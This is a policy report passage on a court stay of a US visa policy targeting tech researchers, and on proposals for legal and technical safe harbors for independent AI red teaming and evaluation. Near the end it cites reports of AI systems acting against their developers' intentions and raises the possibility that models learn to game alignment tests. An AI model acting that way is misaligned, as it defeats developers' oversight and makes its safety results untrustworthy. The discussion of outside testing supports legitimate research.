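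Finally, the government argued that the court should defer to it. In immigration cases the Supreme Court has often asked only whether officials had a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason, and in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) it upheld a broad travel ban under a similarly lenient test. Boasberg doubted that those cases covered a policy that also threatened permanent residents and disrupted an American organisation. He thought the policy would probably fail the lenient test too, since officials could not make private speech a legitimate ground for punishment by calling it censorship. Unlike this policy, the travel ban had been neutral on its face and had followed a worldwide review of other governments' practices.

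Boasberg accepted that the United States could legitimately use the policy against foreign officials who use state power to suppress speech in America, and perhaps against private people who work with them. The action against the Brazilian judges fitted that description. Breton's was "at most a closer case", because he had written to Musk as a commissioner but had left office by the time of the ban.

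These exceptions mattered because the Coalition was challenging the whole policy, so it had to show that a substantial number of the policy's uses were unconstitutional relative to its legitimate ones. This is the least secure part of the ruling. Of the people the department had named, eight were Brazilian judges and only four were private researchers or campaigners. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the cable, which applied to every H-1B applicant with the kind of work history it targeted. The government acknowledged the cable but never released it, so Boasberg relied on a news report of its contents, and the opinion gives no figure for the visas that officers refused because of it. Boasberg reasoned that the fault lay in how the policy selected people and so affected every use of it, but an appeals court might want more evidence.

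### What the court ordered

The Coalition had asked for a stay and a preliminary injunction in its *Plaintiff's Motion for Section 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026). On 14 July Boasberg granted the stay under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs how federal agencies make decisions. The stay suspends the policy itself while the case continues. Many reports, including Ars Technica's *Judge* (2026), called it a preliminary injunction. An injunction would instead order officials to do something or to stop, and a court could punish them for disobeying.

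Immigration law bars lower courts from issuing broad injunctions against the deportation provisions, but an appeals court had ruled three weeks earlier that the bar does not cover stays. A 2025 Supreme Court decision against injunctions that protect people outside a lawsuit did not apply to the stay either. The stay therefore covers everyone in the field, whether or not they belong to the Coalition, as the immigration law firm Fragomen explained in *United States* (2026). It does not end the department's general checks on visa applicants' social media accounts.

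Boasberg did not decide whether the government could exclude or deport Ahmed or anyone else. The judge found only that the Coalition was likely to win on viewpoint discrimination, and therefore did not need to rule on its other claims that the policy was coercive and too vague. Boasberg also refused the Coalition's request for an order against retaliation, because the remaining danger was hypothetical once the policy was suspended. The Coalition may ask again if a concrete threat appears.

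The two sides disagreed about how much the stay covered. The Coalition asked for clarification on 17 August, and the government opposed the request. Boasberg granted part of it on 1 October and called for further argument on the rest. On 4 November the court ruled for the Coalition again, holding that the stay covers a disputed passage that the docket identifies only as "paragraph 8" (Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*). The order settled the scope of the July ruling but did not decide the case.

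Fragomen had expected the government to appeal, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's case page listed no appeal in late November. The usual 60-day deadline for appealing the July order passed in September. The government can still contest the final judgment, and in May it had asked for the whole suit to be dismissed for lack of injury, according to Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al* (2026).

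### The Texas TikTok ban

The Coalition's earlier lawsuit shows how much viewpoint mattered. Texas had banned TikTok, then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, from state devices and networks, including those at public universities, citing the risk that China could obtain users' data. Jacqueline Vickery, a Coalition member at the University of North Texas who studies how young people use social media, had to suspend research and change her teaching. The Coalition sued in July 2023, again with the Knight Institute's lawyers, arguing that the state could not address a data problem by stopping academics from studying a major platform.

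Judge Robert Pitman dismissed the case that December. He treated the state's devices and networks as government property that Texas had not opened to general public debate. A state may restrict speech on such property if the restriction is reasonable and does not favour a viewpoint. Pitman found that the ban met both conditions because Texas had a plausible concern about data, the rule applied regardless of a professor's views on TikTok, and academics could still use the app on their own devices and connections.

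The Texas ban interrupted research more directly than the visa policy did, but the court upheld it because it applied regardless of opinion. The First Amendment protected the Coalition's members when officials punished them for their views, but it did not give them a right to the tools or data they needed, so the Coalition still wants legislation on access.

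## What outside access AI developers should give, and the case for a safe harbor

AI developers can control outside research more tightly than social media companies. Anyone can read many public posts without the platform's help, but researchers generally need an account to test a leading AI model, and only the user and the company see its answers. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, warned that this could make gatekeeping worse than it had been on social media. Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. Developers' terms of service forbid much of it, and a company that detects it can close the researcher's account.

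### What the Coalition asks for

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research published its demands on AI with its second annual report, on 27 October 2026. It wants properly enforced laws that protect access to data and APIs, money for critical study of AI's effects on society, and research infrastructure free of industry and state influence. Its members complain of "closed loop layers", the parts of a system that make the decisions and that outsiders cannot inspect. The Coalition says governments often deploy such systems without knowing that these parts are closed, and so cannot properly assess the risks or check for bias.

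The announcement does not say which data developers should release or to whom. But Longpre and colleagues wrote that, for rigorous testing, researchers often need the numerical scores behind a model's choice of words, the model as it was before the developer trained it to behave acceptably, and lasting access to a fixed version so that others can repeat a test.

The Coalition also helps researchers gather evidence without the companies' cooperation. Its co-founder J. Nathan Matias and Megan Price wrote a paper on involving the public in the science of AI, and more than a hundred people got in touch about it. The Coalition brought them together in a Participatory AI Network, which meets monthly to exchange ideas, feedback and practical help (Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *Participatory AI Research Network* (2026)). At the June 2026 meeting, members described outside projects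 they admired. In one, academics and gig workers pool data from drivers to investigate the algorithms that set the drivers' pay. Another, MindBench, recruits people with a history of mental illness to rate how language models perform in mental health settings. Such projects can show how a system treats people, but not what data the developer trained it on.

### Why developers limit access, and what they offer

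Developers ban attempts to elicit harmful material mainly to deter misuse, since they cannot tell from a prompt why someone wrote it. Privacy is a strong reason to withhold users' conversations, which are often more personal than public posts. But researchers who question a chatbot themselves see only their own conversations, so privacy is a weak reason to stop them.

The argument from trade secrets has become more pressing as outside evaluators start working inside the companies. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had sought significant control over what such evaluators could publish. The two people said the companies feared that evaluators would take information to rivals. The talks had covered having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from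 working at two companies at once. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had agreed that they should have "editorial independence". Another source told Reuters that information a company considers secret can also matter for judging a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

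Evaluators who see unreleased models and training methods could harm the developer's business, so some limits on them are reasonable. That argument hardly applies to researchers who test a public product, because they see only what any customer sees.

The companies' programmes for outside researchers mostly offer cheaper use of those public products. OpenAI gives academics and nonprofits up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for a year, and reviews applications every three months. The topics it wants to support include fairness, misuse and social impact. But according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, participants must still obey its usage policies, and those who lose access because of safety research can only appeal. Anthropic gives free credits for research on safety and alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend), but its programme does not include unreleased models.

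Anthropic does relax its safeguards for some users, who can apply to the cybersecurity and life sciences programmes described in its *Usage Policy*. The cybersecurity programme normally requires participants to let Anthropic retain their data to watch for misuse, and by default it covers only work on an organisation's own code (Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*). It serves people who defend computer systems rather than those who want to scrutinise Anthropic.

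OpenAI's largest commitment has a similar limit. In *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, the company announced free access to its best models for work such as protein modelling and literature reviews, as part of more than $250 million for outside science through 2027. This helps scientists use ChatGPT in their research but gives them no new way to study ChatGPT itself.

### The original proposal, for social media

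In January 2022, the Knight First Amendment Institute drafted a safe harbor for people who study social media, with Coalition co-founder Alex Abdo as lead author.

The proposal addressed two legal risks. A platform can sue researchers for breach of contract if they break its terms of service. It may also be able to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which punishes access to a computer "without authorization". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court narrowed that law, ruling that people who may lawfully see information do not break the law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. But the Court did not decide whether a contract alone can put information off limits.

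The Knight Institute's draft bill would protect projects rather than a licensed class of researchers, so anyone could rely on it. Its drafters chose this approach partly because people without credentials do useful work and partly to keep platforms and the government from deciding who counts as a journalist. The bill covers scraping, data that users donate, and accounts that researchers create to test a platform. Researchers could use these methods to collect public information, details of advertisements, and anything else that the FTC judged safe for users' privacy.

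In return, the researcher must aim to inform the public, use the data for nothing else, protect users' privacy and avoid burdening the platform. The data must not go to a government entity. The platform gives up its right to sue, and the researcher is also safe from prosecution. If the platform sues anyway, the researcher has to prove that the project met the conditions.

The bill would have protected Laura Edelson's team from a lawsuit over Ad Observer, but Facebook could still have closed the researchers' accounts.

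### Protection from lawsuits and from account bans

Longpre and 22 co-authors adapted the idea to AI in March 2024. They asked developers to promise a legal safe harbor, which would protect researchers from lawsuits, and a separate technical safe harbor, which would protect them from bans that cut off their access. Both would cover tests for any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids, from hate speech to help with weapons.

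Under the legal safe harbor, a company waives the terms that would forbid the research and agrees not to sue over it. It also treats the work as authorised under the anti-hacking law and, if someone else sues the researcher, makes it known that the research was in good faith. These promises cannot protect researchers from prosecution. The co-authors insisted that a company should not be the sole judge of good faith, but Meta and Anthropic then reserved that power for themselves.

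Researchers would have to:

- test only the systems that the policy covers
- report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days
- avoid harming users, disrupting systems or destroying data
- stop and report if they come across other people's private data, and delete any copies

Under the technical safe harbor, a company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers who keep to these rules, and restores any accounts it suspends by mistake. It may not block a study because the results would be embarrassing. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and answer for any misuse, which would be traced through API keys. Alternatively, the company could hear appeals after a suspension, ideally with independent reviewers.

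The co-authors knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had already suspended accounts during public-interest research, but they withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. They did describe the case of an artist who had found that Midjourney's image generator reproduced existing works. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Lawsuits were a less immediate threat, though OpenAI had accused the New York Times of hacking ChatGPT to gather evidence for its copyright suit.

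Reporting a flaw to one developer may leave other developers exposed, because the same weakness often affects several models. In 2025 Longpre and more than 30 other researchers proposed a standard report form with rules of good faith, as Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* explains. They also called for large developers to provide infrastructure for outsiders' reports and for a system to share information about flaws between companies, according to MIT News. In July 2026 Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released a first version of such a system, which they describe in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. It can take reports on any general-purpose AI system, but at launch only a few organisations had agreed to receive them.

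The Coalition did not name a safe harbor among its October 2026 demands, although a law protecting access could include one. Edelson and Ethan Zuckerman, who signed the Coalition's founding manifesto, commented on the Knight Institute's draft safe harbor, but the institute said it had not asked them to endorse it. Academics and other researchers built on the Knight proposal to create the AI version. The safe harbor therefore looks like an idea from the Coalition's founders and allies rather than formal Coalition policy.

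### A test for biased advice

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot gives different salary advice to men and women. She sends it the same question 2,000 times, changing only the name of the person asking. The company's terms forbid users to seek discriminatory answers, so her study breaks the terms even though she does nothing to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

Without a safe harbor, an AI company can suspend a researcher's account halfway through a study. She may lose the study and the money she has paid, and some companies offer no appeal. The company could also sue her for breach of contract. Even if it would never sue, her university's lawyers might refuse to approve the project.

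With only a legal safe harbor, the lawyers would have less to worry about, and the researcher could report the bias to the company, wait for the agreed period and publish without fear of a lawsuit. The wait makes more sense for a weakness that attackers could exploit than for biased advice, which publication does not make more dangerous. Legal protection alone would not stop the company from suspending her account before she finished. A technical safe harbor would prevent that if her university had approved the study in advance. Without that approval, she could appeal a suspension and get her account back if she had kept to the rules.

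The Knight Institute's bill would probably not help her, because it defines a platform as a service where users interact publicly. Neither AI safe harbor would give her the training data, so she might prove that the advice differs by sex but still be unable to find out why.

### Could bad actors claim protection?

The Knight Institute asked Facebook in 2018 to exempt public-interest research from its terms. Facebook considered the request for months and then refused, saying it could not tell good-faith from bad-faith uses of the same tools.

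This is a weak objection to a legal safe harbor. After the event, a court judges what the person did, and someone who stole data or hid a flaw in order to exploit it would fail the test and could still be prosecuted. A criminal would also gain little from a promise that requires prompt reporting to the company.

The objection is stronger against a technical safe harbor. A company can sue a fraud later, but it cannot take back dangerous instructions that its model has already given. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged this problem. Appeals avoid it because the account stays closed during the review, but they delay honest researchers. Approval in advance is faster for researchers but requires someone to vet applicants. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme suggests that a company can do this when it wants to. A study of salary advice is far less risky than a test of whether a model helps with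 cyberattacks, so a sensible rule could require advance approval for the most dangerous subjects and leave the rest to appeals.

### Who has adopted a safe harbor

Some companies have accepted parts of the AI proposal. OpenAI extended its existing protection to some academic safety research after reading an early draft of it. Anthropic began paying for reports of new ways around its safeguards in high-risk areas such as biological weapons. This would not help the researcher studying salary advice. Cohere allowed stress testing but made no explicit legal promise. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues concluded in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) that none of the seven developers they had reviewed offered comprehensive protection. By then, more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking for such protection. Klyman and colleagues wanted governments to require safe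 harbors if companies would not adopt them.

In January 2026 HackerOne, a security company that connects organisations with outside testers, published a ready-made safe harbor called the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it exempts good-faith AI research from its terms and promises not to sue. To qualify, researchers must look for a flaw or "unintended outcome", which could include bias, and report it to the company. They may lose protection if they demand payment for findings or copy a model to build a competitor. Companies that adopt the statement do not expressly promise to keep researchers' accounts open, although the exemption removes the usual ground for closing them. Adoption is voluntary, and companies can advertise it with a banner on their HackerOne profile, CyberScoop reports.

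Lawmakers have done less. Senators copied the Knight Institute's text almost word for word into a draft of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. The 2022 version kept a safe harbor for social media research, but the bill failed. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but testing an AI model for biased advice may not count as security research.

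### What the Coalition's surveys can show

The Coalition has surveyed researchers about these obstacles twice. In the 2025 survey, 60 percent reported barriers to essential data, 85 percent called funding their greatest challenge, and nearly 70 percent reported threats to their safety or security. Rebekah Tromble's announcement, *New CITR report on The State of Independent Technology Research*, describes the method as "dozens of interviews, surveys, and case studies" across six continents, but does not give the number of respondents or the response rate. CAAD's *Independent tech researchers are under pressure* says the report drew on nearly 500 researchers in 45 countries, but that is almost certainly the Coalition's membership at the time, which is how TechBullion's *Global Study Flags Alarming Decline in Independent Tech Research* reports the figure.

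In the Coalition's 2026 survey of its members, 72 percent of the AI researchers who answered called developers' lack of transparency a major barrier, and 55 percent of surveyed researchers said their personal safety was getting worse. The Coalition's announcement again omits the sample size and response rate, so readers can't tell how many people these percentages represent. The 2025 survey counted people who had faced threats, not people whose safety was getting worse, so the two safety figures don't show an improvement.

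A survey of members can identify their problems and where the Coalition should direct its help, but not how common those problems are among all researchers. The figures may be too high because people who have clashed with a company have more reason to join and to answer, or too low because those who gave up the field are missing. Other evidence supports the complaint about transparency. Longpre and colleagues cited a 2023 assessment in which developers met, on average, only a quarter of the criteria on policy enforcement and evaluation. A safe harbor would do little to improve transparency, since it protects researchers who test a model but does not require the developer to disclose anything.

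### Present harms and speculative risks

In its 2026 report, the Coalition also claims that funders are neglecting present harms, such as biased decisions, disinformation and lost jobs, in favour of speculative threats. It blames this on US government cuts and on foundations' fear that the Trump administration will punish them for supporting research on subjects like disinformation. As that funding shrinks, the Coalition says, more influence goes to funders close to Silicon Valley, who care more about existential threats than about the power of AI companies. It complains that funding is "flooding towards still-mythical AI sentience".

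The announcement gives no figures to support this. To prove a shift, the Coalition would need totals for both kinds of research over several years and would have to decide how to classify work that serves both, such as methods for inspecting a model's reasoning.

The companies' disclosures about their own programmes do not settle the matter. OpenAI's research credits cover fairness as well as alignment, and its $250 million is for general science. Anthropic's programmes fit the Coalition's description better. Its credits are for safety and alignment, and since early 2025 more than 200 people have taken part in a fellowship that provides funding and mentoring for work on Anthropic's priority questions. These programmes show that the companies choose the subjects they fund, but not that anyone took money away from research on present harms.

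People who study catastrophic risk deny that it is remote. A month before the Coalition's report, Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there had recently been a wave of incidents in which AI systems acted against their developers' intentions. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. She added that a number of researchers and industry leaders now thought the danger of losing control of AI urgent enough to justify slower development. On this view, by the time the harm is well documented, it could be too late to prevent.

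Cotra conceded that the science of this risk is "nascent", so the Coalition has some grounds for calling it speculative. But poor evidence is also a reason to fund more research. The two sides disagree about how to weigh harms that researchers can document now against a possible catastrophe whose likelihood nobody can measure well.

They agree more about access. Cotra argued that companies should make their evidence about risk public, because society cannot develop safety standards from private judgments. Developers publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Researchers checking a developer's claims about bias face the same difficulty.
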